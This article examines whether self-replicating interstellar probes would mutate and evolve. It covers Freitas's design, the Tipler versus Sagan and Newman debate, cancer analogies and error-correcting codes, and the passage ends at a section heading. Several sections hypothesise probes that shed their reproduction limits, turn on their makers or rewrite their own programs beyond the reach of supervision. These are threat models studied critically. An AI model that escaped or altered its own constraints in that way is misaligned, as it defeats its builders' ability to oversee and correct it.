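# Mutation and Natural Selection Among Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes

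## What a self-replicating probe is and what evolution would require

A self-replicating probe is an interstellar machine that flies to a star, mines a moon or an asteroid there, and builds working copies of itself, which it launches towards further stars to do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. Each probe would carry a copy of its parent's instructions, much as a living thing carries a copy of its parents' genes, so physicists, astronomers and biologists have asked whether the probes would also evolve. Copying errors might pile up over many generations, and errors that helped a probe to multiply might spread. The evidence on the question consists of arguments, mathematical models and analogies with cells and computers.

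Most of the arguments first appeared in disputes about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrial intelligence although a single civilisation should have had time to colonise the Galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, cite the usual estimate for colonisation, which Michael Hart calculated in 1975. It is one million to a hundred million years, far less than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years. As Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, recounted in 2026, the physicist Frank Tipler then extended Hart's argument to self-replicating probes. A civilisation would have to pay for only a few of them, and their descendants would fill the Galaxy within 300 million years, so he took the absence of probes here as a sign that nobody else exists. Carl Sagan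 and William Newman disagreed, partly because they thought the danger of mutant probes would stop any sensible civilisation from launching them. Views about mutation have therefore tended to be linked to views about aliens, because anyone who believes that other civilisations are common has to explain why their probes are missing, and runaway mutation is one explanation.

### The probe cycle

Robert Freitas worked out an engineering version of the cycle in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a robotic craft that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. Freitas's probe has to stop so that it can land and build, and the extra fuel for braking raised the launch mass to about 10.7 million tonnes, almost all of it fusion fuel, for a payload of roughly 1,000 tonnes. The craft would accelerate for four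 years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for about four more.

On arrival, the probe enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and sets down a 443-tonne kit of robots. These dig and refine ore, and for the first 500 years they mostly make more machinery like themselves. The installation doubles in mass about every 52 years until it is a factory of 346,000 tonnes. Over the next 500 years the factory builds one complete probe, while balloon-borne plants in the planet's atmosphere collect helium-3 and deuterium to fuel it. Building the factory first saves time, because Freitas calculated that the original kit, working alone, would need 390,000 years to build a single probe. The first copy leaves about 1,000 years after the landing, and another can follow every 500 years. He thought a well-maintained factory might last 5,000 years, long enough to build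 nine probes.

Replication time is the figure that matters most for evolution, but it is a rough estimate. Freitas scaled his masses up from Daedalus, assumed a tenfold improvement on the manufacturing of his day, and offered the design only to show that such a machine was plausible. The design has lasted because few others included numbers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which he later wrote with a co-author, describes it as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe.

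### Blueprint, constructor and copier

Theoretical work on self-replicating machines came before the engineering. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir with many loose parts of about a dozen kinds floating in it, and asked whether the machine could assemble another exactly like itself. He answered with a design that has three working units and a set of instructions. In a probe, these instructions are the blueprint, the stored information from which the probe builds its copies, including the program that governs its behaviour.

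Reproduction begins when a constructor reads the blueprint and assembles the machine it describes. A copier duplicates the blueprint mark by mark, without interpreting it. A control unit runs the constructor and the copier in order, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. If the blueprint describes a constructor, a copier and a control unit, the offspring can reproduce in the same way.

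So the machine must use the blueprint twice, once by reading it to build the offspring's body and once by copying it. If it only read the blueprint, the offspring would have a complete body but no blueprint, and could never reproduce. Adding a description of the blueprint to the blueprint would not help, because the longer text would need its own description, and so on without end. Copying the marks without reading them avoids this regress. Von Neumann pointed out that the process is not circular, because the body is complete before the duplicate blueprint goes in. Freitas used the same method in his probe design. Each memory store on the probe holds about nine trillion bits describing the probe and the factory. Each store also holds instructions for copying its contents onto a blank one, rather than a full description of itself.

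Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene. Cells use DNA in both ways, translating it into proteins and separately replicating it. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* distinguish an active role of the information, when it directs construction, from a passive role, when the copier duplicates it regardless of meaning. Evolution depends on the passive role, because it allows an altered instruction to be copied as faithfully as a sound one.

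A machine could also reproduce without a stored description. Freitas mentions a scheme by Richard Laing in which a machine inspects its own parts and builds from what it finds. Such a probe would pass on its wear and damage, since the inspection would record a worn part as the correct one. With a stored blueprint, damage to the probe's body is not inherited, so it matters a good deal whether an error occurs in the blueprint or in the body.

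### Mutation and manufacturing error

A mutation is a change in the blueprint that a probe passes on to its descendants, while a manufacturing error is a deviation in a built part whose blueprint is still correct.

*Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) limits its probes to a fixed number of offspring each and a fixed number of generations. A mutation could change either limit. Suppose the blueprint stores an offspring limit of ten as the binary number 01010. If a cosmic ray flips the leftmost digit, the number becomes 11010, which is 26. The probe still works, so it builds 26 offspring, and each of them inherits the limit of 26.

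Suppose instead that a machine tool cuts the wall of an engine's reaction chamber slightly too thin. That probe may blow up on the way to the next star. If it survives, its offspring will have walls of the right thickness, because the blueprint they are built from is still correct. Manufacturing errors can build up only when the flawed part is itself a tool for making parts. The biologist Axel Kowald has modelled this case.

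The two kinds of error also need different safeguards. Freitas included inspection robots, called Verifiers, to sample the output of every other machine and check that it meets specification. They would catch the thin wall but pass the probe with 26 offspring, because every part of that probe matches the blueprint it was built from. Catching a mutation requires comparing the blueprint with another copy.

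Von Neumann expected most random changes to a self-replicating machine's instructions to be lethal, because they would wreck the machinery of reproduction. He described an exception in which the instructions also specify a device that plays no part in reproduction. A change to the description of that device would alter the device but leave the machine just as able to copy itself. On a probe, the additional device would be the mission, meaning the surveys the probe makes, the reports it sends home, and any rules it has about inhabited planets. Mutations could therefore alter the things its builders care about without stopping the probe from multiplying.

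### Three conditions for selection

Mutation alone only makes probes different from one another. Selection is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more descendants. It requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit the variation, and that the variation affects how many offspring they leave. A population that meets all three conditions will change under selection, whether it consists of bacteria or machines.

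Variation seems hard to avoid entirely. Freitas lists cosmic rays, internal radioactivity and thermal fluctuations as sources of damage to stored data. With nine trillion bits in each store, an error rate of one per trillion bits copied would leave about nine wrong bits in every new blueprint before any repair. Designers can lower the rate by keeping redundant copies, and how far they can lower it is the main technical point in dispute. Many models set the error rate to zero. In their simulation of probes spreading through 200,000 stars, Nicholson and Forgan assumed that every new probe was an exact copy of its parent. That assumption is reasonable in a study of travel times, but it makes the simulation irrelevant to evolution.

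Changes to the blueprint are inherited in any probe with von Neumann's copier, because the copier reproduces them along with the rest of the blueprint. A lineage, meaning a probe and all its descendants, will keep a change until another error or a repair removes it.

Differences in reproduction are less certain, because selection can act on a mutation only if it affects the number of descendants. A mutation that garbled survey reports would spread only as far as its lineage happened to travel, but one that raised the limit on offspring would give its lineage an advantage. If one lineage launches two probes from each star and another launches three, the tenth generation numbers 1,024 in the first and 59,049 in the second, as long as both still find empty stars. Freitas expected probes with accurate copying and reliable inspection to have the advantage, since more of their offspring would work.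 On that view, selection favours fidelity and tends to preserve the original design. He also thought useful mutations very unlikely in a machine that its designers had already optimised for reproduction. If the designers had deliberately restrained a probe's reproduction, however, a mutation would need only to break the restraint for the lineage to multiply faster.

### Generation depth and total copies

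How much could go wrong depends on generation depth and the total number of copies. Generation depth is the number of successive copyings between the first probe and a given descendant, and the total number of copies is how many probes the whole population ever builds.

Suppose probes start at one edge of a galaxy 100,000 light years across and put one copy at each of its roughly 100 billion stars. The lineage that reaches the far edge goes through 20,000 generations if each probe flies 5 light years to the next star, but only 100 if each flies 1,000 light years. The total is about 100 billion copies either way.

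| Length of each hop | Generation depth at the far edge | Total copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 20,000 | about 100 billion |
| 1,000 light years | 100 | about 100 billion |

How much the blueprint gradually corrupts depends on depth, the number of successive copyings in a lineage. Suppose each copying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a lasting change. About 1 per cent of lineages would carry a change after 100 copyings, and about 86 per cent would after 20,000. Depth also limits how many rounds of selection a lineage can undergo and how much precision can be lost as imprecise tools make further tools.

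The risk of a rare, dangerous mutant depends on the total number of copies made. If one copying in a billion produces a probe that ignores every limit on its reproduction, filling the Galaxy yields about 100 such probes, and longer hops would not reduce that number. To expect fewer than one, the designers would have to make the odds lower than one in 100 billion. Timing also matters, because a mutant among the earliest copies could pass its blueprint to a large part of the Galaxy, while one that appears at the end would have few empty stars left to reach.

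Designers have some choice over the number of generations. In the scheme of Valdes and Freitas, where each probe has *m* offspring and reproduction stops after *G* generations, the total number of probes is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*G*. With ten offspring each, 11 generations are enough for 111 billion probes. Some flights would then have to cover thousands of light years. At Freitas's cruising speed, even 1,000 light years takes more than 8,000 years, and the probe must keep itself in repair throughout, whereas his own craft had to last about fifty years. Longer flights reduce both the number of times probes must be copied and the total travel time. At 1,000 years per stop, 20,000 stops add 20 million years to a crossing that takes about 830,000 years in flight, while 100 stops add only 100,000 years.

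Freitas estimated that significant evolution would take at least a million generations, or about a billion years, whereas exploring the Galaxy would take some ten million years. He took a mutation rate of about one in a million from living genes and in effect calculated how long a mutation would take to appear in a single line of descent. Among billions of probes, a mutation with that probability would occur thousands of times in one generation. His estimate is more plausible for traits that need many successive changes than for the loss of a single restraint.

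### Why home cannot supervise

The speed of light would prevent the builders from monitoring the probes and correcting faults over most of the Galaxy. If a probe 100,000 light years away sent a report home, the reply would arrive 200,000 years later. In that time, a lineage that needs 1,000 years for each probe's first copy and about 50 for a short flight could pass through some 190 generations. Any order from home would therefore reach distant descendants of the probe that sent the report.

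Models of exploration tend to omit this difficulty. Valdes and Freitas had each probe report back through a chain of its ancestors, which allows for the delay but carries news only towards home. Nicholson and Forgan gave each probe instant knowledge of every other probe's position and destination, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

Neighbours are in a better position, because probes 5 light years apart can exchange a question and an answer in 10 years, while a copy takes 500 years to build. One probe could therefore in principle check another's blueprint before the next launch. However, the checking probe would also be a copy, with a blueprint subject to the same errors.

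## Would mutant probes run out of control? Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980) that any civilisation able to build self-replicating probes would do so. He conceded in the paper that the probes might mutate, but thought engineers could make the mutants harmless. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that no sensible civilisation would risk building them. They chose the title to mock Tipler's conclusion that humanity is alone, which they thought gave humans an implausibly special place in the universe.

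### Tipler's argument

*More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, traces the self-replicating probe to J. D. Bernal, who proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft decades before Tipler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that people often credit Tipler with the probe. Tipler used the existing idea to draw a conclusion about aliens.

Tipler assumed that a species interested in interstellar communication would have rockets about as good as ours and would eventually have a universal constructor of roughly human intelligence. Such a machine can build whatever it has instructions for, including itself. He argued that this species would have good reasons to prefer probes to radio. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he pointed out that a probe's makers need not guess which frequency the other species is listening to, because the probe could build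 something impossible to overlook, such as a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles across in orbit around the other species' planet.

The makers would pay for only the first few probes, but readers still disputed the cost in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters that Physics Today printed in March 1982 with a reply from Tipler. Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost 3 to 30 billion dollars, nearly all of it for fuel. A probe a thousand times faster, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would cost about 100 trillion dollars, but he expected falling fuel prices to bring that down to 100 billion within 400 years.

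Tipler's estimate of 300 million years for filling the Galaxy does not quite match the probe speed he gave. At 30 kilometres a second, a probe would take a billion years to travel 100,000 light years. His estimate requires about 100 kilometres a second, the speed that the astronomer Frank Drake attributed to him in the same exchange. The discrepancy matters little, because the Galaxy is more than ten billion years old and either speed leaves plenty of time.

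In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still argued that the absence of probes implies the absence of aliens. He granted that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but called the absence of aliens from the Earth "an undeniable fact". The weak point is the step from what aliens could do to what they would do. Drake complained that arguments of this kind treat whatever is possible as inevitable, and he doubted that anyone would spend so much on a result 100,000 years away. Sagan and Newman offered a different reason not to build the probes, which applies however cheap they become.

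### The case for never building them

The physicist Gregory Benford had already made much of their case in one of the 1982 letters. He wrote that self-reproducing machines will mutate as living things do, might come to compete with their makers for raw materials, and might even return to attack the home world. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reconstructs Sagan and Newman's version. It has four premises:

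1. Probes mutate.
2. Some mutations free a probe from the limits on its reproduction, or turn it against its makers.
3. The descendants of an escaped mutant multiply until they have turned the matter of the Galaxy into probes.
4. Any civilisation wise enough to build probes foresees this and refrains.

If all four hold, the absence of probes is compatible with a Galaxy full of civilisations.

It is hard to deny that probes would mutate. Benford pointed to cosmic rays, and another letter, from Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, argued that copying without errors would take infinite energy. But the builders only need to keep the odds of escape well under one in 100 billion each time a probe is copied.

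It is much less clear how often a mutation would lead to an escape. One flipped bit turned a limit of ten offspring into 26, but only because that imaginary blueprint stored the limit as a single unprotected number. A designer could store it in many places, or make the machinery of reproduction depend on it. Nobody can quantify the chance of escape without a design to examine.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives the figures usually attached to Sagan and Newman for the claim that mutants would consume the Galaxy. Within 150 generations, or on the order of a million years, there would be about 10^47 probes, which would then cannibalise one another. Doubling 150 times gives 1.4 × 10^45, about 70 times too few. Reaching 10^47 takes 156 doublings, or 150 generations in which each probe leaves 2.06 successors instead of two. The number of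 generations and the number of probes therefore agree only loosely, but well enough for an argument about exponential growth.

Physical limits matter more. The Galaxy's stars and gas have a combined mass of roughly 10^41 kilograms, so 10^47 probes could weigh no more than a milligram each. Probes with the 1,000-tonne payload that Tipler assumed would use up all of that matter after about 116 doublings, and sooner in practice, because most of it is hydrogen and helium. Travel time also limits growth. In a million years, a probe at 12 per cent of the speed of light could just cross the Galaxy, but one at Tipler's 30 kilometres a second would travel only 100 light years. Its descendants would run out of reachable matter and have to wait for the edge of the colonised region to reach new stars. The figure of 10^47 therefore assumes unchecked doubling. Sagan and Newman's fear does not depend on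 it, since a lineage that dismantled the planets of every system it reached would still be a disaster.

The premise about prudence is the hardest to defend because it has to hold for every civilisation. Centauri Dreams mentions a principle that the scientist and novelist David Brin called non-exclusiveness, which holds that alien species will not all behave in the same way. If one in a thousand of 100,000 civilisations were reckless, a hundred would launch probes. The more destructive the mutants are, the harder it is to reconcile even one launch with a Galaxy that still consists of stars rather than probes. Sagan and Newman need every civilisation in the Galaxy's history to have refrained from launching, or at least to have been lucky. That is believable for ten civilisations but much less so for a million, and they were defending the view that civilisations are common.

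The premise also holds if a cautious civilisation thinks disaster is unlikely but decides that survey data arriving thousands of years from now are not worth a small chance of losing everything.

Benford suggested a compromise in which civilisations launch probes but confine them to a few hundred parsecs around home. He imagined thousands of such regions with little overlap. A region 300 parsecs in radius is about 2,000 light years across, and the disc of the Galaxy has about 2,500 times its area. A thousand regions would cover 40 per cent of the disc and two thousand would cover 80 per cent, so with thousands of them the Solar System would probably lie inside one. Confinement also depends on a limit in the probes' own blueprints, and the worry is that mutation would remove such a limit.

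### Stopping a mutant at birth

According to Wiley, Tipler answered that machines, unlike living things, have designers. An engineer can plan ahead, which evolution cannot do, and build in a restriction so basic that any mutated copy fails to work at all. Wiley calls such a copy a still-birth and suggests that a simple checksum, a short number calculated from a longer string of data, might be enough to produce one. The parent, or the new probe as it starts up, would recalculate the checksum from the copied blueprint and shut the copy down if the result did not match the original.

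This works very well against random damage. A 32-bit checksum misses about one corrupted copy in 4.3 billion. If all of 100 billion copies contained an error, about 23 would go undetected. With 64 bits, the expected number falls to around five billionths.

The scheme's weakness is that it stops too many probes. If copies of Freitas's blueprint averaged nine errors each before repair, only about one in 8,000 would be perfect, and the checksum would stop all the rest. A factory that builds nine probes in its lifetime would usually leave no working successor, and the expansion would die out. According to Ellery, expansion continues as long as the rate of replication exceeds the rate of failure. With nine offspring per factory, that requires an average of fewer than about 2.2 errors per copy. So error correction has to repair most of the damage before the checksum catches what remains.

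A dangerous probe could also appear if the checking equipment failed. If the check failed in one copying in a million, and a dangerous mutation occurred in one copying in a million, the two would coincide once in a trillion copyings, which gives about a one-in-ten chance over the whole Galaxy. Each additional independent check would reduce that chance much further. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a burst of radiation might damage the blueprint and the checker together, and a flaw in the design of the check would be present in every probe.

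Wiley supports the claim about engineering with an example from computer memory. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep renewing it. Wiley says this happens thousands of times a second for each bit. In standard chips the rate is nearer sixteen, but the total across the world's computers is still enormous, and very few errors go unnoticed. This is good evidence that machines can copy data very accurately, but weaker evidence about probes, because people replace faulty computers and a memory error does not make more computers containing the same error.

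### The comparison with cancer

Wiley also argues that filling the Galaxy would take too few replications to make a probe cancer likely. Placing one probe at each star takes about 10^11 replications, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. Any of those divisions could in principle start a cancer, yet many people never have one. Wiley concludes that, even without engineered safeguards, the risk of a probe cancer anywhere in the Galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. About four people in ten develop cancer at some point, so his ratio implies a chance of roughly 1 in 250,000 for each project to fill the Galaxy.

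Wiley's calculation assumes, without good reason, that a probe replication is as risky as a cell division. A dividing human cell copies about 13 billion bits of DNA, and Freitas's blueprint is about 700 times longer. If the risk grows in proportion to the amount copied, Wiley's margin shrinks from 100,000 to about 140. He also counts only finished probes. In Freitas's design, the factory at each star grows to nearly 800 times the mass of the original kit, largely by having robots make more robots, and a fault in that process could start a runaway too.

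The risk per division is not constant even among animals. A person has about a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives some thirty times as long, but is not much more likely to get cancer. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in the 1970s, and the usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved better defences. This gives Wiley some support, since it shows how far defences can improve. But it also shows that human cells owe their low risk to a very long history in which animals with poor defences died young, and the first probes would have no such history. Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do at least as well as evolution. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and the number of cell divisions cannot settle it.

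A tumour also normally dies with its host, whereas a lineage of escaped probes could leave for another star before the first system ran out of material. The closest biological parallel is a contagious tumour of dogs, whose cells pass from one animal to another during mating and have outlived the dog they came from by thousands of years. One person's cancer can kill only that person, so a risk that people accept in their own bodies might be intolerable when it threatens the Galaxy.

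The figure of 10^11 replications also assumes that every probe respects the limit of one replication per star. After the first escape the number of replications is no longer fixed, and each one is another chance for a mutation that speeds up growth or disables a remaining safeguard. Wiley takes the fact that many tumours are benign as a sign that not every escape leads to unlimited reproduction. But a benign tumour can become malignant when its cells acquire further mutations, and while a body allows decades at most for this, a mildly defective lineage of probes would have millions of years.

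Wiley's estimate of the number of civilisations also causes trouble. To show how puzzling the absence of probes is, he supposes that between 10^5 and 10^10 societies, counting colonies separately, have arisen in the Galaxy, that at least a tenth of them launched probes, and that each of those ran one to ten missions. That gives between 10,000 and 100 billion missions. If each has a 1 in 250,000 chance of an escape, the expected number of escapes ranges from 0.04 to 400,000. The risk looks negligible to a single civilisation, but at the upper end of his range at least one escape is almost certain.

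### Would an intelligent probe notice?

Wiley thinks the fear of runaway probes rests on what he calls biological bias, an unexamined assumption that computers must lack the mental powers of people. He argues that a civilisation a thousand or more years ahead of ours would build probes at least as intelligent as humans, and that such a probe should easily notice that one of its offspring is "severely and harmfully abnormal". If we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explored the Galaxy, he says, we should not expect it of probes.

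An intelligent parent would be a safeguard against gross defects, but it would be less useful against a probe that works perfectly but has a slightly looser limit on how many offspring it makes. A parent whose own blueprint had changed during a long flight would pass on the altered version, and would find nothing wrong if it compared the offspring with itself. If small changes accumulated over many generations, no single parent would see a severe abnormality.

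The test also favours Wiley less than he thinks. Human colonists have broken with the countries that sent them within a few generations, with no change in their genes, and it is easy to imagine some of their descendants expanding in ways that harm everyone else. Wiley rules this out by stipulating that his explorers are wise. Intelligence also adds a danger, because a machine that understands its own program may be able to rewrite it. Tipler had assumed from the start that the probes would have human-level intelligence. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, two Los Alamos scientists who agreed with his main conclusion, still wondered in their 1982 letter how anyone could guarantee that the machines would not turn on their makers.

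The timing also counts against the argument. Wiley says Sagan and Newman imagine builders only slightly more advanced than we are, who recklessly add self-replication to ordinary probes, while Tipler imagines a far older civilisation that makes brilliant ones. But Wiley also estimates that self-replicating probes become feasible within 200 to 500 years of a species' technological rise, which he dates for humanity to about a century ago. On that schedule, civilisations could launch probes centuries before they had the thousand-year lead that he expects to make them wise, and Sagan and Newman feared such early, clumsy launches.

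### How Ellery judged the dispute

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, reviewed the exchange in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). He wrote that no clear winner had emerged in the 1980s but that Tipler had the better case. He called the replies to Tipler weak, including Sagan's explanations based on how societies would behave. He thought Sagan's side had prevailed largely because scientists admired Sagan, while Tipler's theology and Michael Hart's white supremacist leanings had unfairly discredited their argument about probes.

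Ellery also turned Sagan's favourite principle, that there is nothing special about humanity, against him. If humans are developing self-replicating machines, then other technological species should have developed them too, and their probes should be here. As evidence he cited his own group's work on 3D-printing electric motors and electronics from materials found on the Moon and asteroids. Ellery has spent years trying to build such machines, so he is well placed to judge whether they are possible, and perhaps inclined to be hopeful. His evidence does not bear on Sagan and Newman's main claim, that a capable civilisation would choose not to launch them.

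In 2025 he called the runaway argument unwarranted, arguing that biological extinctions prove self-replication can end. The argument he addressed is slightly different from Wiley's. In his summary, the probes consume the Galaxy because self-replication never halts, whereas in Wiley's account a mutation has to break a limit first. Extinctions also offer little reassurance, because life on Earth has continued for more than three billion years even though individual species die out.

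His practical proposals answer the mutation argument more directly. He would combine several layers of error detection and correction with a cap on the number of generations, which he calls a Hayflick limit after the limit on how many times an ordinary human cell can divide. The cap would work as long as it stayed intact. Most human cancers get past the Hayflick limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of their chromosomes, so a probe's generation counter would need to be protected at least as well as the rest of its blueprint.

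## Copying the blueprint without error

A checksum can be used to reject a damaged copy but not to repair it, and a factory that scraps nearly every probe it builds will soon have no successors. Repair requires redundancy, which means storing extra bits so that a probe can work out what a damaged bit used to be. Computer engineers have relied on redundancy since the 1950s, and spacecraft use it today to survive radiation.

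### Majority voting

The simplest method is to keep several complete copies of the blueprint and compare them. If a probe has three, a repair program can check them bit by bit at regular intervals. When it reads 1, 1 and 0, it takes 1 as the correct value and rewrites the 0. With only two copies, the program could detect a mismatch but not determine which copy was right. With three, the majority value is correct unless two copies develop an error at the same bit between checks.

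Storing extra copies of the blueprint greatly reduces errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the blueprint is one exabyte, or 8 × 10^18 bits, almost 900,000 times as long as the one Freitas assumed. Suppose also that each stored bit has a 10^-9 chance of failing between repairs, that failures are independent, and that there is one repair for each copying. A single store would pick up eight billion errors on average between repairs. With three copies, a majority vote gives the wrong bit if two copies fail, which can happen in three ways. The chance per bit is therefore 3 × (10^-9)^2, or 3 × 10^-18, which gives an average of 24 errors across the whole blueprint. With five copies, three must fail together for the vote to go wrong, and with seven, four must.

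| Copies of the blueprint | Expected errors per copying | Expected errors over 10^11 replications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | 8 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^-8 | 8,000 |
| 7 | 3 × 10^-16 | 3 × 10^-5 |

Three copies of the blueprint are too few, because every probe would still inherit about two dozen errors. Five copies would leave about 8,000 altered probes across the Galaxy. With seven, the chance that even one probe in the Galaxy ever inherits a copying error is about 1 in 36,000.

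These results depend on the assumption of one repair per copying. If 10^-9 were the chance of a bit failing in a single day, a probe that took 1,000 years to reproduce would need about 365,000 rounds of repair per generation, and seven copies would let through about ten errors over the whole Galaxy. Nine copies would cut that to 4 × 10^-8. If a memory decays at a steady rate, repairing it ten times as often also reduces the errors that get past seven copies by a factor of a thousand.

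### Error-correcting codes

Storing whole copies of the blueprint is a wasteful form of redundancy. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), an article about alien computer programs, calls majority voting "not very robust" and favors the codes that engineers use for storage discs and space communication. These codes give more protection with fewer added bits.

The simplest ingredient is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that a group of bits contains an even number of ones. If any one bit flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. In 1950, Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a way to locate the flipped bit. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, he had been running jobs on the laboratory's computers at weekends, when nobody was there to restart a machine that stopped at an error.

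Hamming's method uses several parity bits that cover overlapping groups. In the smallest useful version, a block has seven positions, with parity bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 and data in the other four. Parity bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, parity bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and parity bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error. The repair program then flips that bit back. Three extra bits protect four bits of data, whereas keeping three copies would take eight extra bits. However, if two bits in the same block flip, the program flips a third, healthy bit.

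Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published a much stronger code in 1960. It works on symbols of several bits each, so a burst of damage that wipes out a whole symbol counts as one error. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe the version in the international standard for spacecraft, where each block has 223 symbols of data and 32 of redundancy. This version can repair up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in a block, which with eight-bit symbols covers a run of up to 121 damaged bits.

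Under the same assumptions, this code leaves on average about 10^-96 unrepairable blocks each time the exabyte blueprint is copied. It needs 14 per cent more storage, while seven full copies need 600 per cent more and protect the data far less well. At this error rate, independent bit failures are no longer the main concern.

In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information. Below that rate, some code can always make the chance of an error as small as the sender likes, though not zero. Engineers approach the limit by nesting codes, so that one corrects errors that another misses. According to Ellery and Eiben, the resources needed grow linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

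### Inheritance as a communications channel

Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, uses this theory to answer Sagan and Newman. He treats inheritance as a "vertical" communications channel through which each generation sends the blueprint to the next, with radiation damage and copying faults as the noise. Each generation corrects the blueprint before passing it on, so errors do not accumulate. Ellery concludes that designers can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree" and that Sagan's argument is therefore unsound.

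He would protect the most dangerous instructions, such as the number of offspring, with more redundancy than the rest. If the blueprint stored the limit of ten offspring in seven places, the same bit would have to flip in four of them before the next repair to change the limit to 26.

Ellery also argues that the blueprint has to survive only 23 generations. That fits a population that triples each generation, since 3^23 is about 94 billion, but so few generations would again require flights of thousands of light years. His case doesn't really depend on the smaller number, because with seven copies in the exabyte example, even a lineage of 20,000 copyings has only about a 6 in a trillion chance of picking up an error.

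The total number of copies requires a lower error rate than the number of generations does. In their earlier paper, Ellery and Eiben considered machines on the Moon and suggested aiming for one error in 10^15 bits, with a population of at most a million. At that rate, about one in 110 copies of Freitas's nine-trillion-bit blueprint would contain an error. That might be tolerable on the Moon, but 10^11 replications would produce about 900 million altered copies. Keeping the expected number of errors in the Galaxy below one with an exabyte blueprint would require a rate near 10^-30 per bit, which error-correcting codes can reach in theory.

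The resources needed for redundancy depend on the memory, which each probe has to make from local rock. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, chose magnetic core memory, which stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a small ring. It resists radiation well and flew on the Apollo missions, but in the 1960s it held only about a million bits per cubic metre. At that density, one copy of Freitas's blueprint would fill nine million cubic metres, and the exabyte would fill a cube 20 kilometres on each side. A probe like Ellery's therefore needs either a far shorter blueprint or a factory able to make denser memory, which is usually more easily damaged.

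### Eigen's error threshold

Living things have copied genetic information for more than three billion years, far less accurately. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how inaccurate copying can get before selection fails to preserve a sequence.

Let *L* be the length of the sequence, *u* the chance of an error per letter copied, and *s* the number of offspring the fittest type leaves for each one left by its mutants. The chance that a copy has no errors is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. The fittest type produces more offspring than its rivals, but only that fraction of them are perfect. It therefore holds its place only if *s* × e^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, or equivalently:

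*u* × *L* < ln *s*

If the fittest type leaves twice as many offspring as the others, its copies must average fewer than ln 2, or about 0.69, errors each for it to persist. Doubling the length of the sequence halves the error rate per symbol it can tolerate. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* overstates this decline by describing the required rate as falling exponentially with length.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that the model simplifies by assuming one best sequence and treating all mutants as equally inferior to it. Above the threshold, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, the population loses its best sequence and drifts among the possible variants. Biologists often call this an error catastrophe, though others use that name for a separate process in which imprecise machinery builds still less precise machinery.

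HIV has about 9,700 letters of genetic material and makes roughly one error per 30,000 letters copied, or about 0.3 errors per copy of its genome. By Eigen's formula, its best sequence survives only if it leaves at least 1.4 times as many offspring as its mutants. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* places the virus near this limit. Some antiviral drugs exploit the limit by raising a virus's error rate.

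Humans make about one error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation. A person has about 6.4 billion letters, counting both sets of chromosomes, so every child has some 60 to 80 new mutations. Taken literally, the formula would require the fittest humans to leave more than 10^26 times as many offspring as everyone else. The simple model omits two effects that let people survive. Most DNA letters can change without harm, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so selection can remove several bad mutations at once.

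A probe carrying seven copies of the exabyte blueprint is so far below the error threshold that almost any reproductive advantage over its mutants would preserve the original. With three copies and 24 errors per replication, the original would have to leave about 26 billion times as many offspring as its mutants to persist.

But the threshold is the wrong safety standard for a probe. A population can be well below it and still contain mutants, as the five-copy design does with its 8,000 errors. The formula also assumes that the original is the fittest type. If the builders limited the probes' reproduction, a mutant without the limit leaves more offspring, so *s* is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and no error rate satisfies the condition. Selection, which helps repair enzymes preserve a good sequence in living things, would then favour the mutant, so the builders must rely on preventing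 the mutation.

### Why organisms live with errors

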